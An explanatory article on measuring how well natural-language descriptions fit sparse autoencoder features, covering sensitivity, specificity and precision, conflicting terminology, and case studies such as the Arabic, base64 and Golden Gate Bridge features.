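# Describing Sparse Autoencoder Features in Words: Sensitivity, Specificity and the Prediction of Activation Values

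## What a feature description claims and how its errors are counted

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, as a sum of a few features from a large set. Many papers call these features latents. Some seem to stand for a single idea, such as a famous bridge or a bug in a computer program. Researchers give each feature a short description in plain words, also called an explanation or an interpretation. An SAE can have millions of features, far more than people could label by hand, so a second language model usually writes the descriptions. People rely on these descriptions when they search the features or monitor one for signs of trouble, so it matters how well the descriptions fit. Researchers can measure that fit in more than one way.

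### What the autoencoder computes

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it represents every token as a long list of numbers, the activation vector $\mathbf{x}$. Individual entries in this vector are often hard to interpret. Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron in a small language model that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such neurons are called polysemantic. The leading hypothesis is that they result from superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. This would work because few concepts are present at once.

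An SAE tries to undo the packing. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three of them on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Their encoder computes one number for each feature $i$:

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\mathbf{w}^{enc}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b^{enc}_i\right)$$

ReLU leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. A negative bias $b^{enc}_i$ therefore works as a threshold. If the product of $\mathbf{w}^{enc}_i$ and $\mathbf{x}$ is 3.2 and the bias is −1.5, the result is 1.7; if the product is only 0.9, the result is 0. The decoder then tries to rebuild the original vector by adding up one direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ for each of the $F$ features, weighted by the encoder's number, and a constant vector $\mathbf{c}$:

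$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = f_1(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_1 + f_2(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_2 + \dots + f_F(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_F + \mathbf{c}$$

Training minimizes the average of two costs:

$$\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\|\mathbf{d}_i\|$$

The first term grows as the reconstruction gets worse. The second penalizes every active feature in proportion to its strength, which makes the sum sparse. It includes the length of the decoder vector because training could otherwise lower the penalty without changing the output, by shrinking $f_i$ and stretching $\mathbf{d}_i$. Some SAEs drop the second term and keep only the $k$ largest feature values on each token.

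The number $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is the feature's activation value on that token. Templeton and colleagues multiply it by the length of the decoder vector before reporting it, which changes only its scale. A feature fires on a token when its value is above zero, or above a threshold that the researchers state. On an average token, fewer than 300 features fired in each of the three Claude SAEs, which had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. The average feature in the smallest SAE therefore fired on less than 0.03% of tokens.

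The copy is also imperfect. These SAEs explained at least 65% of the variance in the model's activity, which leaves up to 35% unexplained. A feature is part of this copy and is not necessarily a working part of the language model.

The hope behind the method is that features are monosemantic, meaning that each responds to one coherent concept rather than several unrelated ones. This definition is loose, and *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (Filus and Pokuciński, 2026) reports no consensus on how to define or measure monosemanticity. Some measures need a data set with concept labels. Another passes the images that activate a feature through a second network and averages the similarity of the outputs. Filus and Pokuciński found that, for image models, this score depended heavily on the choice of second network and was highest for the one that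 tends to produce similar outputs for all images, whatever they show. Their own measure needs no second network and is based on how many other SAE features the activating images have in common. The two measures can rank features differently. The older one scored a feature that fired on a mix of animals, textures, boats and food as more coherent than one that fired on islands and musical instruments, and the newer one reversed the order.

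All of these scores measure coherence, and a feature can score highly before anyone has named what it responds to.

### Writing a description and testing it

In 2023, OpenAI researchers devised what is now the standard procedure for describing a feature in words, originally for single neurons. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, turned it into an open-source pipeline for SAEs at the research group EleutherAI. They ran 10 million tokens of web text through a language model and its SAEs and recorded where each feature fired. For each feature, they then showed another language model, the explainer, 32-token passages with the activating tokens marked and their activation strengths listed, and asked it for one concise description. A scorer, also a language model, used the description, without the activation values,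 to predict the feature's behavior on other passages.

The prediction can take three forms. In detection, the scorer reads whole passages and predicts which ones activate the feature. In fuzzing, the scorer reads passages with some tokens marked and judges whether those tokens fit the description. In simulation, the scorer predicts an activation value for every token, and the researchers compute the correlation between predicted and true values.

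Detection and fuzzing both produce yes-or-no verdicts. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) gives the usual way to summarize them, balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of positive items that the scorer accepts and the share of negative items that it rejects. Blind guessing gets 50%. Detection and fuzzing are appealing partly because they use fewer prompt tokens than simulation. In a 2024 blog post on an early version of the pipeline, EleutherAI counted about 24,000 prompt tokens to simulate five examples, against fewer than 800 for detection or fuzzing.

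Paulo and colleagues also argue for yes-or-no tests on principle. An SAE feature is zero almost everywhere, so a predictor that detected only whether the feature fires, and output its average nonzero value whenever it does, could already capture most of the variance. They therefore think a description should work as a binary classifier that separates the text on which the feature fires from the rest. This choice about what a description is for makes errors easy to count but leaves out how strongly the feature fires.

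### Four counts and three rates

A description can be compared with a feature token by token. Each token either matches the description or doesn't, and the feature either fires on it or doesn't, so there are four possible outcomes. Suppose a text has 1,000,000 tokens, the feature fires on 1,000 of them, the description matches 3,000, and the two groups share 800 tokens.

| | Feature fires | Feature silent | Total |
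|---|---|---|---|
| Description matches | 800 | 2,200 | 3,000 |
| Description does not match | 200 | 996,800 | 997,000 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Three rates follow:

- Description sensitivity is the share of firing tokens that match the description: 800 out of 1,000, or 80%. Another name for it is recall.
- Description specificity is the share of silent tokens that do not match: 996,800 out of 999,000, or 99.8%.
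- Description precision is the share of matching tokens on which the feature fires: 800 out of 3,000, or 27%.

A reader who saw only the 80% and the 99.8% would think this a good description. Yet on nearly three quarters of the tokens it picks out, the feature is silent. The culprit is rarity. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026), which has nothing to do with SAEs, states the general relation. Write $p$ for the share of tokens on which the feature fires:

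$$\text{precision} = \frac{p \cdot \text{sensitivity}}{p \cdot \text{sensitivity} + (1-p)(1-\text{specificity})}$$

Here $p$ is 0.001, so there are 999 silent tokens for every firing one, and an error rate of 0.22% on the silent tokens is enough for false alarms to outnumber the hits. Raising precision to 80% at the same sensitivity would require cutting the false alarms from 2,200 to 200, a specificity of 99.98%. Accuracy is even less useful, because the description in the example is right on 99.76% of tokens, while a description that matched nothing would be right on 99.9%.

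The firing rate in the example is realistic, though perhaps high. In *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained a close relative of an SAE that allows exactly 32 of its 32,768 features to be active on a token. Its average feature therefore fires on about one token in a thousand. Many features fire much less often. In a 131,000-feature SAE for Google's Gemma 2 9B model, Paulo and colleagues found that about 30% of features fired no more than 200 times in 10 million tokens. At that rate, a description with the example's sensitivity and specificity would have a precision below 1%.

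Common test designs hide the problem because they use equal numbers of activating and non-activating items. Paulo and colleagues compared settings of their pipeline on 100 passages of each kind per feature. If tokens from the example were sampled the same way, the 100 non-activating ones would contain 0.22 false alarms on average. About four in five such tests would contain no false alarms, and balanced accuracy would be near 90%. The figures would differ for passages, but a randomly chosen non-activating passage is usually easy to reject. In the 2024 post, EleutherAI called the random counterexamples in its own tests a weak signal for precision.

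*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) tests metrics for this problem with two checks. The first doubles the set of inputs that match a correct description by adding random others. The second deletes a random half of the matches. Either change makes the description worse, so a usable metric should fall, and the paper requires a fall of at least 0.001. For a perfect description of the feature above, the first check adds 1,000 wrong tokens to the 1,000 right ones. Precision drops from 100% to 50%, but balanced accuracy drops only from 1 to 0.9995, which is less than the required fall.

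Five of the 18 metrics passed both checks: correlation, cosine similarity, the area under the precision-recall curve, the F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) and intersection over union (the number of cases that both match the description and activate the feature, divided by the number that do either). Recall, accuracy and balanced accuracy each failed at least one. The description in the worked example has an F1 score of 40% and an intersection over union of 25%, which better reflect how reliable it would be in use.

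Any such figure also depends on choices that the formula does not show. Oikarinen and colleagues list three besides the metric: who or what decides whether an input matches the description, whether each input is a token or a whole text, and which texts are included in the test.

### Two meanings of specificity

Different papers use the words "specificity" and "sensitivity" for different quantities. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) uses specificity for the probability that a concept is present when the feature fires, and sensitivity for the probability that the feature fires when the concept is present. Anthropic's researchers are judging the feature as a detector of the concept.

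EleutherAI, in a blog post on predicting activations from descriptions, goes the other way round. There, sensitivity means correctly identifying the active features and specificity means correctly identifying the inactive ones. The description, in the hands of a scorer, is now the detector, and the feature's actual firing is the standard. (That post also counts across all the features at one token, where the table above counts across all the tokens for one feature. The definitions carry over unchanged.)

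Both usages make sense from where they start. Put side by side with the numbers of the example, they come out like this:

| Quantity | In the example | Anthropic's term | EleutherAI's term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of firing tokens that match | 80% | specificity | sensitivity, recall |
| Share of matching tokens on which the feature fires | 27% | sensitivity | precision |
| Share of silent tokens that do not match | 99.8% | none | specificity |

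So a paper in the Anthropic tradition that reports high specificity has shown that the concept is present when the feature fires, but not that the feature stays inactive elsewhere, in the sense of the bottom row, or that it fires on most instances of the concept. Oikarinen and colleagues use recall and precision the way EleutherAI does.

Specifying whether "sensitivity" refers to the description or the feature removes most of the ambiguity. Description sensitivity is the quantity in the top row. Feature sensitivity is the probability that the feature fires when its concept is present. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) uses the term this way, for the probability that a feature activates on texts similar to those that already activate it. Feature sensitivity equals description precision when the description names the feature's concept correctly, but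 the two can differ widely when it doesn't.

### Why one concept is not yet a description

The 2024 post from EleutherAI gives a simple example of an inaccurate description. A feature fires on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". Describing it as firing on "stop" covers every activating text, but also many others. Describing it as firing on "stop" after "don't" produces no false alarms, but misses every "won't stop". The feature responds to one concept, and even if it always responds to that concept, the first description has low precision.

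Oikarinen and colleagues calculate precision and recall for a similar case, a neuron that fires on pets, using six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. "Animal" has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, "cat" has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.33, and only "pet" scores 1 on both. Knowing that a neuron is monosemantic tells us that there is one right description, but not which of these words it is.

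The right level of generality for describing a real feature is hard to judge from a handful of passages. Templeton and colleagues found a feature that fired on a misspelled variable name in Python code. "Typos" would have been a natural description, but the feature also fired on similar bugs in C and Scheme, and not on typos in English prose. "Typos in code" was too narrow, since the feature also fired on division by zero and on invalid input to functions. They settled on a broad variety of errors in code, and added that they had not shown the feature to cover all of them. Each of these descriptions of the same feature would have given different counts in the four boxes.

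An automatic explainer is given one sample of passages and usually cannot run follow-up tests of this kind. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) reports five descriptions of one feature in the small model Pythia-160M, from five samples of the same corpus. One was "Academic paper sections like Abstract and Introduction" and another was "Technical questions or discussions, often from forums". These are related, but searching for text that fits one would turn up rather different material from searching for text that fits the other.

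Sometimes a description is wrong in a way that ordinary text does not reveal. *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) discusses a feature for the expression "under someone's belt" that had the description "belt". When a language model rated existing passages for the presence of the concept, the description did well, presumably because passages with the expression do mention a belt and most other passages don't. When the model wrote new passages from the description, they activated the feature poorly. Only the second test probes precision here, because it produces passages about ordinary belts.

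A feature's activations also vary in strength. The Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet activates most strongly on references to the bridge and more weakly on similar bridges and related tourist attractions. A description that names only the bridge accounts for the high values but not the lower ones. Whether that omission counts as an error depends on where the researchers set the threshold for firing.

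An accurate description doesn't imply that a feature is monosemantic either. Puri and colleagues point out that a polysemantic feature, one that responds to several unrelated topics, could still have an accurate description if the description lists them all.

It is therefore hard to tell what caused a bad score. If 2,200 tokens match the description but don't activate the feature, the description may be too broad, the description may be right and the feature unreliable, or the scorer may have misjudged which tokens match. The four counts can be identical in all three cases. Tian and colleagues stress the second possibility for SAEs, whose features are learned approximations. One known mechanism is absorption, in which a general feature such as "math" fails to activate where a more specific one such as "algebra" activates instead. In *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*,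 Paulo and Belrose (2026) object to the standard procedure because it is difficult to separate how well the description was written and scored from how interpretable the feature is.

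## The Arabic, DNA, base64 and Hebrew features of a one-layer model

When a language model scores a description, a bad score may come from the model's mistakes. For a few concepts, a short program can do the scoring instead. Bricken and colleagues chose four such concepts for their 2023 study: Arabic script, Hebrew script, DNA sequences written as letters, and base64, which encodes data as ordinary characters and looks like the string at the end of a YouTube link.

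They trained a tiny language model on 100 billion tokens of text. It had one layer, with 512 neurons in the part they examined. They trained SAEs of several sizes on 8 billion activation vectors and concentrated on one with 4,096 features. To see whether the same features reappeared, they repeated the process with a second model that differed only in its random starting point.

### A description written as code

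For each concept, Bricken and colleagues wrote a formula that gives a score to every token. They call it a proxy:

$$\text{score}(s) = \log\frac{P(s \mid \text{concept})}{P(s)}$$

Here $s$ is a string that ends with the token in question. The numerator is the probability of the string in text that fits the concept, and the denominator is its probability in the data as a whole. A positive score means the string is more typical of the concept than of text in general. The estimate of $P(s)$ is the product of the overall frequencies of the string's tokens.

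For DNA, the numerator is the string's probability if its letters are drawn uniformly at random from A, T, C and G. For six letters, this is $(1/4)^6$, or 1 in 4,096. If those letters make up two tokens, and each token accounts for one in 100,000 tokens of ordinary text, $P(s)$ is $10^{-10}$. The ratio is about 2.4 million and its natural logarithm is 14.7, so the string counts as DNA. The base64 proxy works the same way with 64 permitted characters.

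The script proxies use the fact that Arabic and Hebrew characters occupy their own blocks in Unicode, the standard numbering of characters. Bayes' rule turns the ratio into $P(\text{Arabic} \mid s)/P(\text{Arabic})$. The numerator is 1 if every character in the string is Arabic and $10^{-10}$ otherwise. If Arabic makes up 0.13% of the data, the score is about 6.6 for an Arabic string and −16.4 for any other, which amounts to a yes-or-no rule. Only tokens that hold a fragment of a character get intermediate scores, based on how often that fragment occurs in Arabic text. Because a feature's activation can also depend on earlier tokens, the proxy tries strings of different lengths and keeps the highest score.

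A rule like this is a proxy for a perfect description applied by a perfect scorer. It can be applied in the same way to 40 million tokens, so no disagreement with the feature can come from a language model's scoring errors. However, each of the four rules was itself wrong in some cases.

Concepts that code can recognize also help catch faulty tests. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used amino acids for this purpose in a protein model, where the identity of each one is known exactly. The test asked a language model to spot the odd one out among several examples. On 20 amino-acid controls, the language model's accuracy was 17% when it could write only 16 tokens and 97% when it could write 512. Without the controls, the low score might have looked like a fault in the features.

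### What the Arabic feature catches and misses

Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the Arabic feature fires, a more than 600-fold difference. The feature also responds to Farsi and Urdu, which use the same script. The 81% is the description sensitivity of "Arabic script", which Bricken and colleagues call the feature's specificity. The share rises with activation strength, from 25% among the weakest activations to 98% above a value of 5.

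Description specificity is again high simply because the concept is rare, however many Arabic tokens the feature misses.

The main Arabic feature misses some Arabic text. In a random sample of Arabic text, it did not fire on any of the five examples of the prefix "al-", the Arabic equivalent of "the". A second Arabic feature fired in exactly those places. The model's tokenizer also splits many Arabic characters into two tokens. The main feature typically fires only on the last token, while a third feature fires on the first. Bricken and colleagues report that another feature often fires in the rare places that a main feature misses.

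So "Arabic script" is too broad a description of this feature, even though nearly everything that activates it strongly is Arabic. One could fix the description by adding exceptions for "al-" and for the first parts of split characters. If someone had built a monitor on this feature alone, believing it covered all Arabic text, the monitor would be harder to fix because it would need the companion features too.

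The Arabic feature also affects what the model writes. When Bricken and colleagues gave the model the numbers from 1 to 10 and held the feature at its highest observed value, the model continued in Arabic script. Looking at single neurons would not have led them to the feature. Among the 20 examples that most strongly activated each neuron, they found Arabic for only one neuron, and in only one of its examples. The neuron that best matched the feature's activity responded to a mixture of non-English languages. In *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Deng, Wan and colleagues also found some features strongly tied to particular languages in much larger models.

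### Four correlations and their shortfalls

Bricken and colleagues computed the Pearson correlation between each proxy and its feature's activation values to combine hits, misses and false alarms in one number. They also looked for the most similar feature in the second model and correlated the two features' activation values.

| Feature | Correlation with its proxy | Correlation with its counterpart in the second model | Main explanation for the shortfall from the proxy |
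|---|---|---|---|
| DNA | 0.80 | 0.92 | The proxy is too narrow |
| Arabic | 0.74 | 0.91 | Other features cover part of the script |
| Hebrew | 0.55 | 0.92 | Another feature covers part of the script |
| base64 | 0.38 | 0.85 | The proxy is too broad |

A correlation of 0.74 is better than it may sound. If both the description and the feature gave plain yes-or-no answers, and both were rarely positive, their correlation would be roughly

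$$r \approx \sqrt{\text{description sensitivity} \times \text{description precision}}$$

The description in the earlier example, with a sensitivity of 80% and a precision of 27%, would get a correlation of 0.46. Real features also vary in strength, and a yes-or-no rule cannot follow that variation. Suppose that a rule picks out exactly the right tokens, on which the activation values have mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$. For a rare feature, the correlation is then about $m/\sqrt{m^2+s^2}$. If $s$ equals $m$, even this flawless rule gets only 0.71. But false alarms at very low activation values, such as the Arabic feature's weak activations on other text, hardly reduce the correlation.

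The proxy for the DNA feature is narrower than the feature itself. It allows only the four letters, so it rejects sequences with spaces, punctuation or missing bases, such as "TGG AGT". The feature fires on these sequences anyway. It also fires on the characters just before the letters in "5'-TCT", which are not DNA but indicate that DNA follows. In a grid of random examples, Bricken and colleagues found that the feature did indicate DNA in all but two of the cases where it disagreed with the proxy. In one case the proxy was positive but the feature did not fire until the next token. Some delay is understandable, because a few capital letters at the start of a sequence could be almost anything, but a scorer given the description "DNA sequences" would still count it as an error.

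The base64 proxy is too broad. Hexadecimal strings, which use only the digits and the letters A to F, also score high because they look so unlike ordinary text, but they have their own feature. The proxy compares base64 only with text in general, not with hexadecimal. An eight-character hexadecimal string is $4^8$, or 65,536, times as probable when its characters are drawn from 16 equally likely ones as when they are drawn from 64, but this doesn't affect its score. If the proxy and the feature were both binary and the feature fired only on base64, a correlation of 0.38 would mean that the proxy was positive about seven times as often as the feature fired. Bricken and colleagues believe that the proxy's breadth explains most of the shortfall in correlation. A proxy that excluded hexadecimal would test this directly.

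Breadth is probably only part of the explanation, because the SAE also has three features for base64 itself. The one in the table fires mostly on letters, and another fires mostly on single digits. The tokenizer would have merged two adjacent digits into one token, so the token after a single digit is not going to be a digit, and the digit feature makes different predictions accordingly. The third feature followed no obvious rule at first. Bricken and colleagues noticed that it responded strongly to "ICAgICAg", the base64 code for six spaces, and later found that it fires more strongly on base64 that encodes readable text. The label "base64" would have been true of its activating examples but would not have distinguished them from other base64.

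In an SAE with 512 features, a single feature seems to fire on every token of a base64 string. An SAE with 4,096 features has three base64 features, and one with 16,384 has many more. Bricken and colleagues call this feature splitting. The same description can therefore be accurate for a feature in a small SAE but too broad for the features it splits into in a larger one, even though both SAEs are trained on the same language model.

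The Hebrew feature resembles the Arabic one. When the tokenizer splits Hebrew characters, most begin with the same fragment. A companion feature fires on that fragment and predicts the rest of the character, which Bricken and colleagues think may explain some of the Hebrew feature's misses. The proxy also causes some apparent errors. It counts spaces and punctuation as non-Hebrew even in the middle of a Hebrew sentence, because they lie outside the Hebrew Unicode block, and some of them activate the feature strongly. The feature also fires weakly on other languages with their own scripts, which looks more like a real lack of specificity.

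The correlation with the proxy falls by more than half going down the table, but the correlation with the counterpart hardly changes until base64, where it is still 0.85. Features that training reproduces this closely are unlikely to be random mixtures. A low correlation with the proxy is therefore weak evidence against a feature until someone has inspected the cases where the feature and the proxy disagree.

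### Weak activations

That leaves the weak activations of the Arabic feature, three quarters of which fall on tokens that the proxy does not count as Arabic. Bricken (2025), in *Sparse Representations in Artificial and Biological Neural Networks*, a dissertation that reprints the study, gives three hypotheses:

- The proxy is imperfect. It rejects characters that Arabic shares with other scripts, such as a newline on which the feature fired.
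- The language model is imperfect but calibrated. If the activation value reflects something like confidence that the text is Arabic, weak activations should often be wrong.
- The SAE is imperfect. If it has fewer features than the language model uses, the missing ones may show up as low values spread over many of the features it did learn.

The first hypothesis is certainly part of the answer, but probably not all of it. The Arabic feature's counterpart in the second model was purer at values between 0 and 1, even though Bricken and colleagues judged both features with the same proxy. The second hypothesis fits because even the weakest activations are informative. The 25% share of Arabic among them is almost 200 times the overall share.

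Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) later supported the third in *Feature Hedging*, where they showed that an SAE with too few features merges parts of correlated ones, and that the problem gets worse as the SAE gets narrower. They consider it almost certain that SAEs for large language models have too few features and that the features are correlated. Bricken and colleagues also kept finding new features as they enlarged their dictionary to 131,072, so 4,096 was probably too few.

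They mention the related possibility that a feature's direction is slightly off. If it tilts by 10 degrees toward a neighboring concept, it picks up about 17% of that concept's strength. The feature would still respond almost as strongly to the right concept, but would also respond weakly to the wrong one, which is the pattern in question.

Paulo and Belrose later studied weak activations without using descriptions. They showed a judge four passages that activated a feature and one that did not, and asked for the odd one out. The four activating passages all came from the same tenth of the feature's activations, ranked by strength. Accuracy was up to 20% higher for the strongest tenth than for the weakest, so weak activations are harder to make sense of. They are not just noise, though, because accuracy for even the weakest tenth was well above the 20% expected from guessing, and for the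 most interpretable features it stayed above 75%.

In a second version, all five passages activated the feature, and the odd one differed only in how strongly. If activation values measured intensity consistently, the task should get easier as the gap in strength grows, whether the odd passage is the strong one or the weak one. The judge, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1, found a very weak passage among very strong ones 51% of the time, but found a strong passage among weak ones only about 13% of the time, which is worse than chance. These results count against the idea that most features only mark one concept as present or absent, but they don't show that activation values measure intensity consistently either. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) describes the size of an activation as not well understood, and its method for testing hypotheses with SAE features ignores it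 by default.

### Do the strong activations matter more?

Bricken and colleagues argue that a description of a feature should above all be accurate for strong activations. In a one-layer model, a feature's effect on the scores of possible next tokens is proportional to its activation value, apart from a rescaling step, so a value of 6 has about twelve times the effect of a value of 0.5. They acknowledge that the argument rests on conjecture for larger models.

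A simplified version of the Arabic feature shows how weighting activations by their value can change the share that are Arabic. Suppose the feature has only weak activations, with a value of 0.5, and strong ones, with a value of 6, and that 25% of the weak ones and 98% of the strong ones are Arabic. For 81% of all activations to be Arabic, about 23% must be weak. Weighting each activation by its value raises the Arabic share from 81% to 96%. Bricken and colleagues plotted the real feature's activations with this weighting and found that most of the total came from Arabic script.

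However, the argument depends on how a feature's values are distributed. If they fell off exponentially, with a mean one tenth of the maximum, less than 2% of the feature's activations would lie in the top 60% of the range, and these would contribute only about 9% of the total activation. A description that fitted only that part of the range would miss most of the feature's activity, whether measured by number of activations or by total activation.

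*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a critique of the 2024 follow-up on Claude 3 Sonnet, makes a similar complaint. Anthropic's feature displays take examples from evenly spaced intervals of activation strength, and readers cannot tell when an interval holds only a tiny share of the activations. The critique suggests printing that share next to each interval. That seems to me the minimum for any description based on the strongest examples.

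Another response is to raise the threshold for firing. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* counts a feature as firing only when it reaches 60% of its maximum, and separately reports a correlation that includes the weak activations. With a threshold of 5, the Arabic feature would fire almost exclusively on Arabic, but it would not count as firing on Arabic tokens that activate it less strongly. The higher threshold therefore increases description sensitivity but lowers precision.

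### Features that code cannot recognize

Bricken and colleagues say they cherry-picked the four features because they were easy to analyze, so the results show what is possible in a favorable case. Few concepts have their own alphabet, and it would be very hard to write a formula for text about fantasy games, another of their examples.

For a random sample of features, they relied on a human rater instead. Adam Jermyn, one of the authors, scored 412 activation intervals from 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. The intervals divided the range from zero to the maximum into 11 equal parts, because a neuron that mixes several concepts can look as if it has only one when a rater sees just the strongest examples. He first formed an interpretation from all the intervals and from the next tokens that the feature made more likely. He then gave up to 3 points for confidence in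 it, up to 5 for how well the activating tokens fitted, up to 3 for how well the promoted tokens fitted, and up to 3 for how specific it was. (A bonus point was available when the promoted tokens fitted only in part, but the maximum was still 14.)

The median score was 12 for feature intervals and 0 for neurons, which means the rater could not form any interpretation of the typical neuron. Intervals of stronger activation fitted the interpretation better than weaker ones. Many features were consistent over the whole range, while some were consistent over the top 60% and quickly became harder to interpret below that. Most activations are small, so they fall in the intervals that fitted worst. There was only one rater, and he had a stake in the project, although the blinding makes the comparison with neurons fairly convincing.

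To cover more features, the researchers had Claude describe each one from example passages. In a new session, Claude then used the description to predict activation values from 0 to 9 on passages it had not seen, which is a form of simulation. The researchers scored 540 predictions per feature with Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the predicted and true values rather than their exact sizes. Claude did significantly better on features than on neurons. It also used the descriptions to guess which next tokens each feature or neuron would promote, and was right 74% of the time on average for features and 58% for neurons, where chance is 50%.

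The rank correlations were computed on a mix of text that favors high scores. Half the passages came from across the feature's activation range, although a typical feature is inactive almost everywhere. To correct for this, Bricken and colleagues also computed scores that weight each token by how common its kind is. For a feature that fires on one token in 10,000, a token from an interval with a tenth of the activations gets a weight of 0.00001, against 1 for a token from a random passage. With these weights, many features scored close to zero. The researchers don't treat these scores as the true measure of the descriptions, because the weighted score depends almost entirely on text where the feature is inactive. It heavily penalizes even a small rate of false alarms, and it can reward a description that leads Claude to predict zero nearly everywhere.

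They also ran a control on a model that had learned nothing, which they made by shuffling the entries of each weight matrix in the language model. They trained an SAE on this model and put its features through the same test. The median rank correlation was higher for the shuffled model than for the real one. Many of the shuffled model's features fired on one particular token, such as "file" or "nature", which made them trivial to describe and predict. Among the remaining features, the real model's scored higher, and the shuffled model's did about as well as neurons. Human raters also favored the real model, partly because they took the promoted tokens into account. A description can thus predict a feature's activations very well when the feature only reflects which token is present, so a high score alone is not evidence that the language model learned the concept.

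## The Golden Gate Bridge and brain science features of Claude 3 Sonnet

No short program can tell whether a passage is about neuroscience, so when Anthropic's researchers moved from the one-layer model to Claude 3 Sonnet, they had to give up the formulas that had recognized Arabic and DNA. Templeton and colleagues had a language model, Claude 3 Opus, judge the text instead, which reintroduces mistakes by the scorer.

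"Scaling Monosemanticity" examines four features whose meanings looked straightforward, and warns that they are not typical of the rest. The features for the Golden Gate Bridge and for "discussions of neuroscience and related academic research on brains or minds" come from the SAE with 34 million features. The features for transit infrastructure and for monuments and popular tourist attractions come from the SAE with 1 million features.

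### Rating the text that activates a feature

For each feature, Opus looked at about 1,000 activations from the SAE's training data and scored how well the description matched the text:

- 3 if the feature cleanly picks out the activating text
- 2 if the link to that text is loose, or the description fits words close by
- 1 if the description fits only a more distant part of the passage, or is only vaguely related
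- 0 if the description has nothing to do with the passage, compared with ordinary internet text

The researchers also checked some examples by hand. For all four features, strong activations closely matched the feature's description, and weaker activations matched it less well, as with the Arabic feature.

Templeton and colleagues repeat two explanations from the one-layer study: weak values may reflect low confidence, and the SAE is imperfect. They add that a feature may respond strongly to central examples of a concept and weakly to related ones. Features whose directions are almost but not exactly at right angles may also interfere with each other inside Claude itself. The description may also be slightly wrong in a way that shows mainly at low values.

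The last explanation may fit the transit feature. It fires strongly on trains, ferries, tunnels and bridges, but also on wormholes, and weakly on mechanical instructions about which through-holes to use for which parts. If the feature is described as "transit infrastructure", its activation on through-holes looks like a mistake. "Ways through or across something" would cover them, but a handful of examples is weak evidence for changing the description.

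These ratings measure description sensitivity, which Anthropic calls specificity. Opus saw only text on which the feature fires, so a description could be far too broad without lowering its ratings. For the bridge feature, "famous places" might well get higher ratings than "the Golden Gate Bridge", because it would also fit many of the weaker activations.

Opus also rated randomly chosen features and neurons on the same scale. The features scored significantly higher than neurons from the preceding layer, so their advantage does not depend on the choice of four attractive examples. This comparison does not show how closely a typical feature matches its description.

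### Does the name fit the bridge feature?

*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects to the name "the Golden Gate Bridge feature", comparing it to calling water "the drowning liquid". According to the critique, the name fits only at very high activations, which are less than 10% of the times the feature fires, and Opus rated the bridge irrelevant at the median activation.

Templeton and colleagues published the ratings as a plot and gave no proportions in the text, and the critique says its 10% was estimated by eye from that plot. The claim is right in direction, since Templeton and colleagues report that the strongest activations are essentially all references to the bridge and that weaker ones include other things. The 10% figure is much less certain, and it also depends on the cutoff, because a reader who accepts a score of 2 will count more activations as fitting than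 one who requires a 3.

The claim about the median matters more because it bears on the cause. If the weak activations fell on other San Francisco landmarks, as Templeton and colleagues suggest some do, Opus should have given them at least a 1 for being vaguely related. A median of 0 would mean that a large share of the activations fall on text with no real connection to the bridge. Interference and an imperfect SAE could explain those activations, but a slightly better description or a gradual fading from central to related examples would not. Anthropic could settle the numbers by publishing the counts, since with 1,000 randomly drawn activations, the standard error on a share of 10% is only about one percentage point.

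Mowshowitz (2024), in *Easily Interpretable Summary of New Interpretability Paper*, reads the same plot more favorably. He describes the match as essentially total for strong activations and still substantial for weak ones, with many failures coming from related concepts. He warns about selection effects, since three of the four features concern physical objects. The two readings differ partly because Mowshowitz describes the match at each level of strength, while the critique counts activations and estimates that nearly all of them are below the level where the name fits. They still conflict over the middle of the range, which Mowshowitz's reading treats as "substantial" and the critique treats as "irrelevant".

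A commenter on the critique proposed weighting activations by strength, as Bricken and colleagues had done for the Arabic feature. If the name fits only the top 10% of activations, and these are on average ten times as strong as the others, they account for 53% of the total. Templeton and colleagues also consider strong activations the most important, and add that setting weak ones to zero can improve the match between the name and the activations without making the SAE's reconstruction much worse. The commenter accepts that removing weak activations still does some damage, which means the model's later layers use them to some extent.

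Whether the weak activations matter depends on how the feature is used. Templeton and colleagues held the bridge feature at ten times its highest observed value, and Claude began to identify itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. For such steering, the name only has to be correct for strong activations, but weak activations can matter for monitoring. The critique gives the example of shutting down an AI whenever its "code error" feature fires too often. If the feature also fires on many other things, the monitor will give too many false alarms, and raising the threshold will let some real errors through.

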